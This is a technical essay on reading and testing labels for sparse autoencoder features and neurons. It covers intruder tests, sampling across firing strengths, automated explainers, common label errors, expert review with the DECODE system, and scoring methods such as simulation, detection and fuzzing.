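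Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praised the work but objected that this is not an "apples-to-apples" jump from 1.7% to 90%. The model changed, and so did the unit, from a neuron to a pole. The change in standard may matter most, because requiring one main job while allowing small related offshoots could be a much easier test to pass. The Hindustan Times reports a figure that avoids the change of model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way, so the uncertainty is in what counts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as "one thing".

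Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks several of the essay's examples still look mixed, and called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". The Hindustan Times reports another of Nanda's reservations, that people may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture.

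*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tests descriptions on new text, which is the right way to settle whether a pattern is real. A language model given a neuron's description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages on which the neuron fired. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so the description "cars" could do well even if the neuron responded only to the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

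Cammarata's argument is about neurons, not SAE features. If it is right, researchers have less need to train SAEs, but any particular SAE feature may still not be clean, and its label may still be inaccurate.

### The intruder test

The intruder test is a more disciplined way to check whether a feature's examples share anything. A judge sees five short passages and tries to pick the intruder, the one on which the feature doesn't fire. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The judge never sees or writes a label, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone describes the feature.

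Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the test to SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each passage was 32 tokens long. In the real examples, they highlighted the tokens on which the feature fired. The intruder came from passages on which other features fired, and they highlighted the same number of its tokens at random. All four real examples in a trial came from the same tenth of the feature's range of firing strengths, so they could score strong and weak firings separately.

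They judged the trials themselves and picked the intruder 65% of the time on average over 56 features, and 78% of the time on the strongest tenth. If a judge who doesn't recognise the pattern guesses at random, these scores correspond to recognising it in about 56% and 73% of trials. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) raised the number of features to 105 in the later conference version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. The average score was 64%, and the strongest tenth again scored 78%. The averages are fairly reliable, but scores for single features are not, because the human judges saw about 10 to 20 trials per feature. With 15 trials, a score of 65% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The judges had also designed the test, so people who are new to SAEs might do worse.

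Language models ranked the features about as well as a second human judge did. In the 2025 version, the scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Claude usually rated the features as harder to interpret than the humans did.

Passing the test means a judge can see something the examples have in common, which could be the event, a word that often appears with it, or even the layout of the highlights.

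### Trials that give away the answer

A protein study showed how easily the highlights can do this. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Boltz-1 takes a chain of amino acids as input, and each position in the chain is called a residue. They gave their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five stretches of 33 residues with some residues highlighted.

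Each real example was centred on the point where the feature was strongest, so its middle residue was always highlighted. An intruder with the same number of highlights in random places usually had no highlight on its middle residue. A rule that used only the positions of the highlights could therefore find the intruder 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook fixed this by copying the pattern of highlights from another of the feature's real examples onto the intruder. The same rule then found the intruder in 20.4% of 5,640 trials.

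A smaller cue remained because the copied pattern could come from a different strength range, which sometimes gave the intruder an unusual number of highlights. The judge was right in 48% of trials where the intruder's count stood out and in 32% of the others. This cue accounted for about 3 percentage points of the judge's 34.3% overall accuracy.

Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random tokens in their intruders. They note that many features fire on several adjacent tokens, so scattered highlights might have helped the judges spot the intruder in some trials. They do not report how often a rule that uses only the highlights would pick out the intruder. Every intruder test should include this check, which takes very little work.

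A badly built test can also make good features look bad. Jedryszek and Crook first limited the judge's answer to 16 tokens. On 20 features that they already knew tracked a single amino acid, the judge scored 17%, no better than guessing. With 512 tokens it scored 97%. They built this set only because an early pilot gave suspiciously flat results. Without the set, they would probably have concluded that the SAE was uninterpretable.

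Even the repaired test measured less than it seemed to, because a rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted scored 36.3%, slightly better than the language model. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the real examples, the model's score fell to 15.3%. There was no sign that it used the surrounding context. The prompt's instruction to start with the amino acid's identity probably made this worse.

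In text, a judge could likewise spot the intruder by noticing that four passages highlight "regards" and one doesn't. A feature for duplicate messages and a feature for the word "regards" could both pass the test this way. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that share the obvious property of the real examples and differ only in context. For duplicate messages, a good intruder would be a stock phrase that recurs in two different messages.

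### Strong and weak firings

Paulo and Belrose found weak firings harder to interpret than strong ones. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher on the strongest tenth of firings than on the weakest tenth, where it was still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even on weak firings, while for the others it dropped more sharply. A feature that scores well on its strongest firings may therefore be clear throughout or become vague as its firings weaken.

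In a variant of the test, the feature fires on all five passages, but one comes from a different tenth of its firing strengths. If a feature meant one thing and were simply on or off, a reader could only guess which passage was the odd one. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the other four were from the strongest tenth and the odd one was from the weakest. When the four were weak, it did no better than guessing, and when the odd one was strong, it scored about 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps strong firings have something specific in common, while weak ones are a looser mixture in which a strong example doesn't look out of place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features have more than one meaning, are not simply on or off, or both.

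Two features from the protein study show the difference. One fires on the amino acid glutamine and the other on the amino acid leucine. Among firings above 60% of each feature's maximum strength, 65% of the first feature's are on glutamine and all of the second's are on leucine. At a threshold of 15%, the glutamine share falls to 8%, while the leucine share is still 67%. From the top examples alone, both features would seem to track an amino acid, one a little less reliably than the other.

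Weak activations can also be related to the label without fitting it. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that fires more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Someone searching for mentions of the Titanic would count these weaker activations as false alarms.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the reader takes some examples from each part of the strength range. In the duplicate-message example, two firings from each tenth of the list would give about 8 duplicates in 20, the same as a random sample, but the standard error of the estimated precision would be about 8 percentage points instead of 11. The reader would also see duplicates become rarer towards the bottom of the list, which is more useful than the average.

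The tenths must contain equal numbers of firings for this to work. Some tools divide the range by strength instead, into equal steps up to the maximum, and then most firings fall into the lowest steps. In that case the precision in each range has to be weighted by the share of firings in it:

precision = Σ (share of firings in range) × (precision in range)

Suppose 60% of a feature's firings are in the weakest range, where precision is 10%; 30% are in the middle range, where it is 80%; and 10% are in the top range, where it is 100%. The plain average of the three precisions is 63%, but the feature's overall precision, weighted by each range's share of firings, is 6% + 24% + 10% = 40%.

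The case for reading mostly strong firings seems to be better for some models than for others. If weak activations do little, a description of the strong ones covers most of what the network uses. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), allowed 23 open models the same rise in loss and measured the share of neurons each had to keep. The Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9%, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen model. These results are about neurons, so they are only suggestive for SAE features.

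Someone asking what the network does with a feature can reasonably concentrate on the strong firings. If the feature is used to detect an event, the reader should sample down to the chosen threshold, because every firing above it counts, whether or not the network uses it.

### Window length, highlighting and corpus

A window is the stretch of text a reader sees around a firing. Short windows are quicker to read, but they can cut off the reason for the firing. If a feature fires on a duplicate message and the first copy is 500 tokens earlier, a 32-token window shows only an ordinary message, and the reader might label the feature "polite greetings". Short windows cause the same problem for the code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues found, which kept firing long after the misspelled variable.

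Long windows also make it more likely that several passages will share something by accident, because they contain more words, and readers already tend to find patterns. A sensible compromise is to begin with a short window and open the full document whenever the label depends on something earlier. Paulo and Belrose used 32 tokens throughout, so their scores don't show how much the length matters. Those scores may be too low for features that depend on distant text.

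Most language models process text from left to right, so words after a feature fires can't have caused the firing. A pattern found only in those words might be misleading, but it might also reveal what the model was about to predict. Cammarata's tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only earlier text. Cammarata looked more closely and found that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

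Highlighting shows the reader which token to explain. Without it, a feature that fires on commas in legal contracts looks like a feature for contracts. But the reader may look only at the highlighted word and miss the context, as the judge in the protein study did. If the highlighting marks only whether the feature fired, weak and strong firings look the same, which grading the colour by strength avoids.

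Paulo and Belrose's experiments suggest that the highlighting marks carry a lot of information. They also scored features with a small model that measures how similar passages are. Its scores correlated with the human results at 0.42 before extra training and 0.78 after. They suspect the model did worse at first partly because it didn't understand the marks, though the training could have improved it in other ways.

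The corpus searched for examples can change the label altogether, as it did for neuron 221. It also determines the maximum activation found. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. A dashboard therefore shows only the strongest examples from one corpus, and a threshold such as 60% of the maximum depends on that corpus.

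A general web corpus is a reasonable place to start, but anyone who plans to use a feature on customer emails or game transcripts should also read examples where it fires on that kind of text. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, including those outside the training data. Top examples from ordinary text are least informative about those situations.

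### When the top examples share several traits

Better sampling doesn't help when two properties nearly always occur together. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied SAE features in two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The top images for one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers. But the birds also had prominent tails and similar poses, and were often in flight, so the feature could have responded to any of these.

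To separate the traits, Gu and colleagues changed the feature and looked at what happened to the picture. An image model computes activations x for each patch of an image. Where the feature had strength f and direction d, they replaced x with

x′ = x + (γ − 1) f d

and used another network, a decoder, to turn the altered activations back into an image. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles its strength. Strengthening the pale-tail feature turned the tail a brighter white, which points to colour and away from pose or flight. In another case, two features fired on nearly identical images and regions, and the edits suggested that one tracked whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was.

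They also measured whether the edited images helped a judge predict which images make a feature fire more strongly. For 1,000 features in each setting, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, saw evidence about a feature and then chose between two new images. The two images were similar overall, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures below are for DINOv3.

| Evidence shown to the judge | North American birds | ImageNet (everyday objects) |
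|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding edits to the top images raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across four datasets and both models, while adding images on which the feature was weak raised it by five. When the judge already had both the top images and the weak ones, edits added about one more point. They helped in seven of the eight settings and lowered accuracy in the other, ImageNet with DINOv3.

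Edits can therefore answer a question that top images leave open, as with the pale tail. For most features, though, a few examples of what the feature ignores were more useful and much easier to get. Edits are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues changed a patch feature and measured it again, its strength moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so a visible change in the picture doesn't always come from the feature someone meant to change.

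## Writing a label from the examples

A label turns a set of examples into a testable claim. A language model called the explainer writes most labels.

### What the explainer receives

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens of general text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens. They put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired and listed the strengths after each passage, such as 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". Kim and colleagues adapted this procedure two years later.

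The explainer had to describe briefly what the marked words and their passages had in common. Its instructions let it ignore uninformative examples and prohibited listing several possible interpretations. These rules make labels tidier but can hide problems. An example that looks uninformative may be the one that contradicts the label, and a feature with two meanings will get a label for only one of them or a vague label that covers both. The explainer also saw no passages where the feature did not activate, so it had to guess where the pattern stopped.

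The prompt includes a worked example with three idioms, "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" as the answer. Three passages are hardly enough to establish that the feature involves positive sentiment, so the example shows how an accidental trait can get into a label.

Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. Most changes to the prompt made little difference. Median scores stayed between 0.73 and 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5, whether or not the prompt included activation strengths or instructions to reason step by step. Labels from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored only slightly higher, and both models' labels were about as good as a person's.

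The same feature can get different labels even when the averages are similar. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that labels depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of explainer, and that explainers often write overly broad summaries. Features that never fire get no label, and in an SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% did not fire once in the ten million tokens.

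### Labels from the feature's effect on the output

The procedure above describes a feature by what makes it fire. We can also describe it by the tokens it makes the model more likely to write next, which a Neuronpedia dashboard lists.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to do this. The cheaper one needs no text. It takes the feature's direction d, rescales it with the model's final normalisation step, and multiplies it by W, the table of weights that the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

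w = W · norm(d)

The explainer then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest. The other method runs 32 random passages through the model, forces the feature to a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

One of their features fired on text about business and competition, which suggests a label about finance. Strengthening it made the model write about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For 100 features, they compared a label based on the text that activates the feature (the input label) with one based on the effect of strengthening it (the output label). The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input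 label, and for 13% the labels had no clear relation.

Labels written from a feature's outputs were better at predicting its effect on the model's text, while labels written from its inputs were usually better at predicting which sentences activate it. To test the effect on text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened a feature and had a language model use the label to pick the resulting text from three sets, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma features, the language model chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from inputs and 55% to 57% with labels from outputs. On the test of which sentences activate a feature, giving the explainer both kinds of evidence raised the pass rate from about 57% to 67%. That test is lenient, though, because a label passes if sentences that fit it activate the feature even slightly more, on average, than unrelated ones.

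An event record lists what is in a text, so the input label is the natural one to compare with it. The output label can still explain firings that look like mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on "trade" and makes "war" more likely. A token-by-token comparison with mentions of war would count every firing as a false alarm, although the feature may be firing one word before the mention. Paulo and colleagues found a feature of this kind that made a model write words about reputation. Its input label scored only 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5.

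Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output labels to write prompts for features that had seemed never to fire, and activated 62% of these features in one type of SAE and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts had only two tokens, a marker for the start of the text and one word. This shows that the features can fire, but not what they would respond to in ordinary writing.

### Explainers that test their own labels

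An explainer that writes a label and stops never finds out whether it was wrong. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system that goes on to test its hypotheses. OpenAI's GPT-5 does all the writing and judging, in these steps:

1. Read the ten top-activating examples and propose four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not make the feature fire.
2. Write a short text to test each hypothesis, run it through the model that has the SAE, and measure the feature's strength.
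3. Accept the hypothesis, reject it, revise it, or keep it and try a different text.
4. Repeat until every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected or the turns run out, then write a label from those that survived.

Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as responding to multithreading (running parts of a program at the same time), and especially to locks, which stop those parts from interfering with each other. SAGE confirmed that the feature fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java, but found that it did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door". The final label excludes ordinary uses of "lock", which is useful to anyone searching text that isn't code.

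Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on three models at four layers each, with GPT-5 as the explainer for both. In the first test, a language model wrote new sentences from each label, and a sentence succeeded if it pushed the feature above half its highest known strength. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and layer, 59% of sentences succeeded with SAGE's labels and 30% with Neuronpedia's. In the second test, a model used the label to predict the feature's strength on each token of existing text. The average correlation with the true strengths was 0.64 with Neuronpedia's labels and only slightly higher, 0.71, with SAGE's.

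The smaller gain is more relevant to finding events in real text. SAGE refines its labels by writing sentences that activate the feature, so we should expect it to do well on the first test. The experiment covered only ten features per layer, 120 in all. The labels can also be hard to use. One begins "m-final subword detector" and goes on to rank endings such as "UM" and "OM" by strength.

### Explainers trained on activations

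He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model for the task. Their explainer reads no examples. It is a copy of the model under study, and it receives the feature's direction as an extra activation in an early layer, scaled to match the activation already there. It learns in two stages:

1. It learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels, using 10,000 features in the case of Gemma-2-9B.
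2. For each of 5,000 other features, it writes six candidate labels. Another language model writes four short texts from each label, and the label's score is the highest strength that any of the four reaches. Training then teaches the explainer to prefer the best label to a plausible one that scored at least 15% lower. The researchers repeat this stage once with the improved explainer.

He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new features per layer. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of sentences written from its labels strongly activated the feature, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure is close to the one the researchers trained on, although they used different prompts, so their test with people is more informative. Three annotators judged 50 features each. For each feature, they read a label and two similar texts, one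 that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it, and chose the one they thought would activate it.

| Source of the label | Correct out of 50, average |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude, through Neuronpedia | 40.67 |
| GPT-5, through Neuronpedia | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 |

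Guessing would give 25%, so the default labels were not much help. The lead over the default labels is far too large to be chance, but the 6-point lead over Claude's could be chance. With 150 judgements per method, its standard error is about 4 points, even if we treat all the judgements as independent. The test also used strong examples, so it doesn't show whether the labels fit the weaker firings.

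The training reward probably makes labels too specific, because the score is the feature's highest strength in four texts and a label can raise it by listing many possible triggers. One feature's default label was about web development, while SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart, one of its libraries, a particular file and several technical terms. A text containing nearly all of these activated the feature well above the highest strength Neuronpedia had on record, but this doesn't show which terms mattered. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate labels per feature, the labels got better at activating features but worse at describing their effect on the output.

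*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to write labels from directions alone. The model worked on features left out of its training and on separately trained SAEs, and a small adapter extended it to other language models. Explainers like these don't need examples to write a label, but a person who wants to check the label still has to collect them.

### Common errors in labels

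A label can be too broad. Neuronpedia described a feature in Qwen3-4b as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". Han and colleagues tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature stayed at zero, but it did respond to "can't". Someone who trusted the original label would think the feature was missing most contractions.

A label written only from a feature's strongest examples can be too narrow. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer used such examples to write a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Given examples of all strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 and 0.74 on two tests, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. With the narrow label, every mention of Buffy would look like a false alarm.

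A wider sample of examples doesn't always help. For another feature, the wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored little better than guessing. The label from the strongest examples, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89.

A label can miss that a feature responds to a spelling or grammar pattern. Neuronpedia labeled a feature in GPT-OSS-20b as being about land-based habitats, animals and planets. The feature responded to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it, so it would miss an article about lions that never used the word. Ma and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples included "Initially, I need to examine the steps", which looks like reasoning. The feature also fired on instructions for physical tasks with the same grammar, and it did not fire on a paraphrase that began "Grasping the request".

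Given the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", a language model scored 0.90 at recognising the right tokens but only 0.43 at picking out the right passages. The feature fired on "is" only in some sentences, such as "this is technically correct syntax", and the label left out whatever distinguishes them.

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. McCann overstates the harm a little, because features in different layers can respond to the same thing, and the collection has many features on closely related grammatical topics. But some of the 101 had notes such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which the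 label leaves out. Of the 70 features in the collection with notes, 39 had a note that qualified the label with a word such as "mostly" or "except", so copying only the label loses these qualifications.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system that helps people find such errors across a whole SAE. They used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 examples, five from each of four bands of activation strength, and with labels from three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label had three scores for how well it predicted where the feature fires. DECODE also grouped similar phrases from the three labels to summarize what they had in common.

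The user puts each feature into one of five categories:

- Well explained: the labels fit the examples.
- Missed syntax: the labels omit a shared spelling or word-part pattern.
- Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic, field or tone.
- Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern.
- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own.

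Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each used the system for about two hours. They labelled features the system selected as typical or difficult, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. The table gives the final counts.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features categorised by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
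| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts agreed that about half the features had good labels and that most of the others were noisy. If so, the SAE is a bigger problem than the explainers. But the classifier assigned more than 99% of these categories, and the features it learned from were not a random sample. It extrapolated the counts for missed syntax, 70 and 1,187, from three and six hand-labelled features. "Noisy" means only that an expert saw no pattern in 20 examples. Kim and colleagues accept that features with several meanings, or with a clear effect only on the output, may need their own category.

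To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues needed a set of correct answers. They took the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 categorised these independently, without seeing the experts' decisions, and the author then read Claude's reasons and settled the final answers. This took about eight hours, so the author had more time per feature than the experts did. Still, the answers are one person's reading of categories that their own team had defined, and Claude may have influenced them. Kim and colleagues say that the set is not ground truth.

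They scored each method by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one category:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so the missed context category, which has 11 features, counts as much as the largest one.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| Single experts | 0.40, 0.37, 0.41 |
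| Pairs of experts | 0.53, 0.54, 0.50 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |

One expert scored barely better than no expert and three scored much better, apparently because a classifier filled in the labels that a single expert hadn't assigned by hand. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, about the same as the group, while the labels that the classifier extended from them scored 0.23 to 0.29. Every feature had a hand label from at least one expert, so combining the experts replaced the classifier's guesses with human decisions. Of the extra correct answers, 158 came from this replacement and only 9 from majority voting.

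The experts correctly classified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while the automatic scores correctly classified only 10% and misclassified 58% as well explained. But the automatic scores correctly classified more of the well-explained features, 84% compared with 55% to 75% for the experts.

Cohen's kappa for agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts mostly disagreed about how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones. Only 33 features had hand labels from more than one expert. If the kappas come from these, each pair shared about 20 features on average, so the figures are very rough.

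### Reading the machine's label first

Experts 1 and 3 formed an idea from the examples before reading the summary of what the explainers had agreed on. Expert 2 read the summary first. One feature was summarized as "missing". Expert 2 looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the labels. Expert 2 then noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the idea, and changed the verdict to well explained. The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to judge new evidence by what one saw first, and report no such effect in the other two experts.

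Anchoring usually makes people trust a suggestion too much. Here it first made Expert 2 reject labels that were apparently right, perhaps because the summary led the expert to look for one word instead of an idea. The study also can't rule out that Expert 2 later reversed decisions out of deference to the machine.

Three people are too few to settle the matter. Nobody assigned the reading orders at random, and if one of the three experts was going to reverse some labels for an unrelated reason, there was a one in three chance that it would be the one who read the summary first. Even a unanimous result would be weak evidence, because if only 37% of researchers behaved in some way, all three people in a random sample would still do so about 5% of the time.

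Stronger evidence comes from a preregistered experiment outside interpretability, in which 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara 2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*). Those who saw themes suggested by a language model adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of themes significantly, and they felt more confident. They were no faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. Grading the language model against these people's answers raised its measured performance.

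The last result matters for labels because if people read an automatic label and then judge whether it is right, their approval partly reflects the label's influence on them. However, choosing themes from a list is a different task from interpreting a feature, and the suggestions may often have been good.

### A working order

Reading the examples first costs little, and the evidence favours it. Someone who has to label a feature could work in this order:

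1. Hide any existing label. Read examples from across the range of strengths, taken from the kind of text in which the events occur, along with some similar passages on which the feature is silent.
2. Write one sentence that names both the tokens on which the feature fires and the context they need. Then write down the most plausible rival, which will often be a word, a spelling or a grammatical form.
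3. Write a few short texts that would separate the two, such as the same word in another context and the same idea in other words, and run them. Expert 3 asked for exactly this option in DECODE.
4. Look at the tokens that the feature makes more likely, especially if the examples seem to have nothing in common.
5. Now read the automatic labels, from more than one explainer if possible. Change the first label only if particular examples or new tests support the change, and keep both versions.
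6. Record the exceptions, the strength above which the label holds, and the text it came from. Check whether similar features have the same label.
7. Ask a second person to label the unclear cases without seeing the first person's answer.

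## Testing whether the label predicts when the feature fires

A good label should let someone who has never seen the feature predict where it fires. To test a label, researchers usually give it to a second language model, the scorer, along with new text. The scorer predicts where the feature will fire, and the researchers compare those predictions with where it actually fires.

### Four ways to score a label

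The oldest method is simulation. Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, to test labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths s and the true strengths a:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) ÷ √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In simulation, a prediction that is off by one word can score below 0. Suppose a feature fires only on the last word of a five-word passage, with strength 10, and the scorer predicts a strength of 10 on the fourth word and 0 on the others. Then r is −0.25, even though the scorer correctly predicted that the feature fires in this passage.

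Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact strengths matters less than telling the passages where a feature fires from the vast majority where it is silent. They proposed several cheaper tests that treat the label as a classifier:

- Detection: the scorer reads the label and five passages, and answers yes or no for each, depending on whether it thinks the feature fires anywhere in the passage.
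- Fuzzing: each passage has some tokens marked. In the true examples the feature fired on the marked tokens, and in the false ones it did not. The scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label.
- Embedding: a small model measures how similar in meaning each passage is to the label. The most similar passages should be the ones where the feature fires.

With equal numbers of firing and silent examples, the score for detection and fuzzing is the plain accuracy:

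score = ½ × (share of firing examples judged correctly + share of silent examples judged correctly)

The embedding score is the chance that a randomly chosen passage where the feature fires is more similar to the label than a randomly chosen passage where it doesn't, a measure called the AUROC. If a scorer gives only yes-or-no answers and ties count as half, the AUROC equals the accuracy above. Guessing scores 0.5 on all three tests.

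Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. Embedding costs about $50.

### When two scores disagree

The scores often disagree, which can show what is wrong with a label. For example, the linking-verb label scored well on fuzzing and badly on detection because it named the right kind of word but left out the context. Paulo and colleagues give three more cases, with the labels shortened here.

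| Label | High score | Low score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses with query parameters | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 | Right text, but not which part of the address |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 | The feature fires on words such as "plus", which say little about a passage's topic |
| Verbs, prepositions and adverbs of movement | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 | Right kind of passage, wrong words |

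The web-address case shows a weakness in fuzzing. The false examples had their marks in other text, so the scorer only had to recognise a web address. Similarly, the label "legal contracts" could pass both detection and fuzzing for a feature that fires only on the commas in contracts. Simulation would expose the mistake, as would a fuzzing test that moved the marks to words in the same contracts.

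Across 800 labels, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection and 0.28 with embedding. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). With only 81 labels, the gaps between the top three could be due to chance. Embedding is useful for sorting labels quickly, but too crude to show whether a particular label is right.

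### Which firings the scorer sees

The duplicate-message feature fires on 2,000 tokens, 800 in duplicate messages and 1,200 in stock phrases. Suppose its label is "duplicate message", each firing is in a different passage, and the scorer always correctly identifies whether a message is a duplicate.

If the firing examples are a random sample, 40% of them are duplicates. The scorer predicts that the feature fires on duplicates and nowhere else, so it gets 40% of the firing examples right. Only 200 of the 998,000 silent tokens are duplicates, so it gets nearly all the silent examples right. The detection score is ½ × (0.40 + 1.00) = 0.70.

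| Firings used in the test | Judged correctly | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Strongest tenth | 98% | 0.99 |
| Strongest half | 68% | 0.84 |
| All | 40% | 0.70 |

The label, the feature and the scorer are the same in every row, so interpreting a score of 0.99 requires knowing which firings the test used. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten firings from each tenth of the strength range. They found that labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages where the feature doesn't fire, but that their accuracy fell faster as firings weakened. A test that used only strong firings would not have shown this drop.

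The same arithmetic applies to published scores. The median detection score for the trained SAE in that study was 0.74. If the scorer made no mistakes on passages where the feature was silent, it accepted a label with that score on only 48% of the passages where the feature fired.

A better label could raise the label score without making the feature more useful, because the score measures only how well the label describes the feature. "Duplicate messages and stock phrases" would score close to 1.0, as long as stock phrases are rare in the text where the feature doesn't fire. But 60% of the firings would still be false alarms for someone looking for duplicates, so the feature's precision for duplicates would stay at 40%.

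A detection score is also a poor measure of recall. Suppose duplicates covered 80,000 tokens instead of 1,000 and the feature still fired on only 800 of them. Its recall would be 1% instead of 80%, but the score would fall only from 0.70 to 0.66, because fewer than 8% of random silent passages would contain a duplicate.

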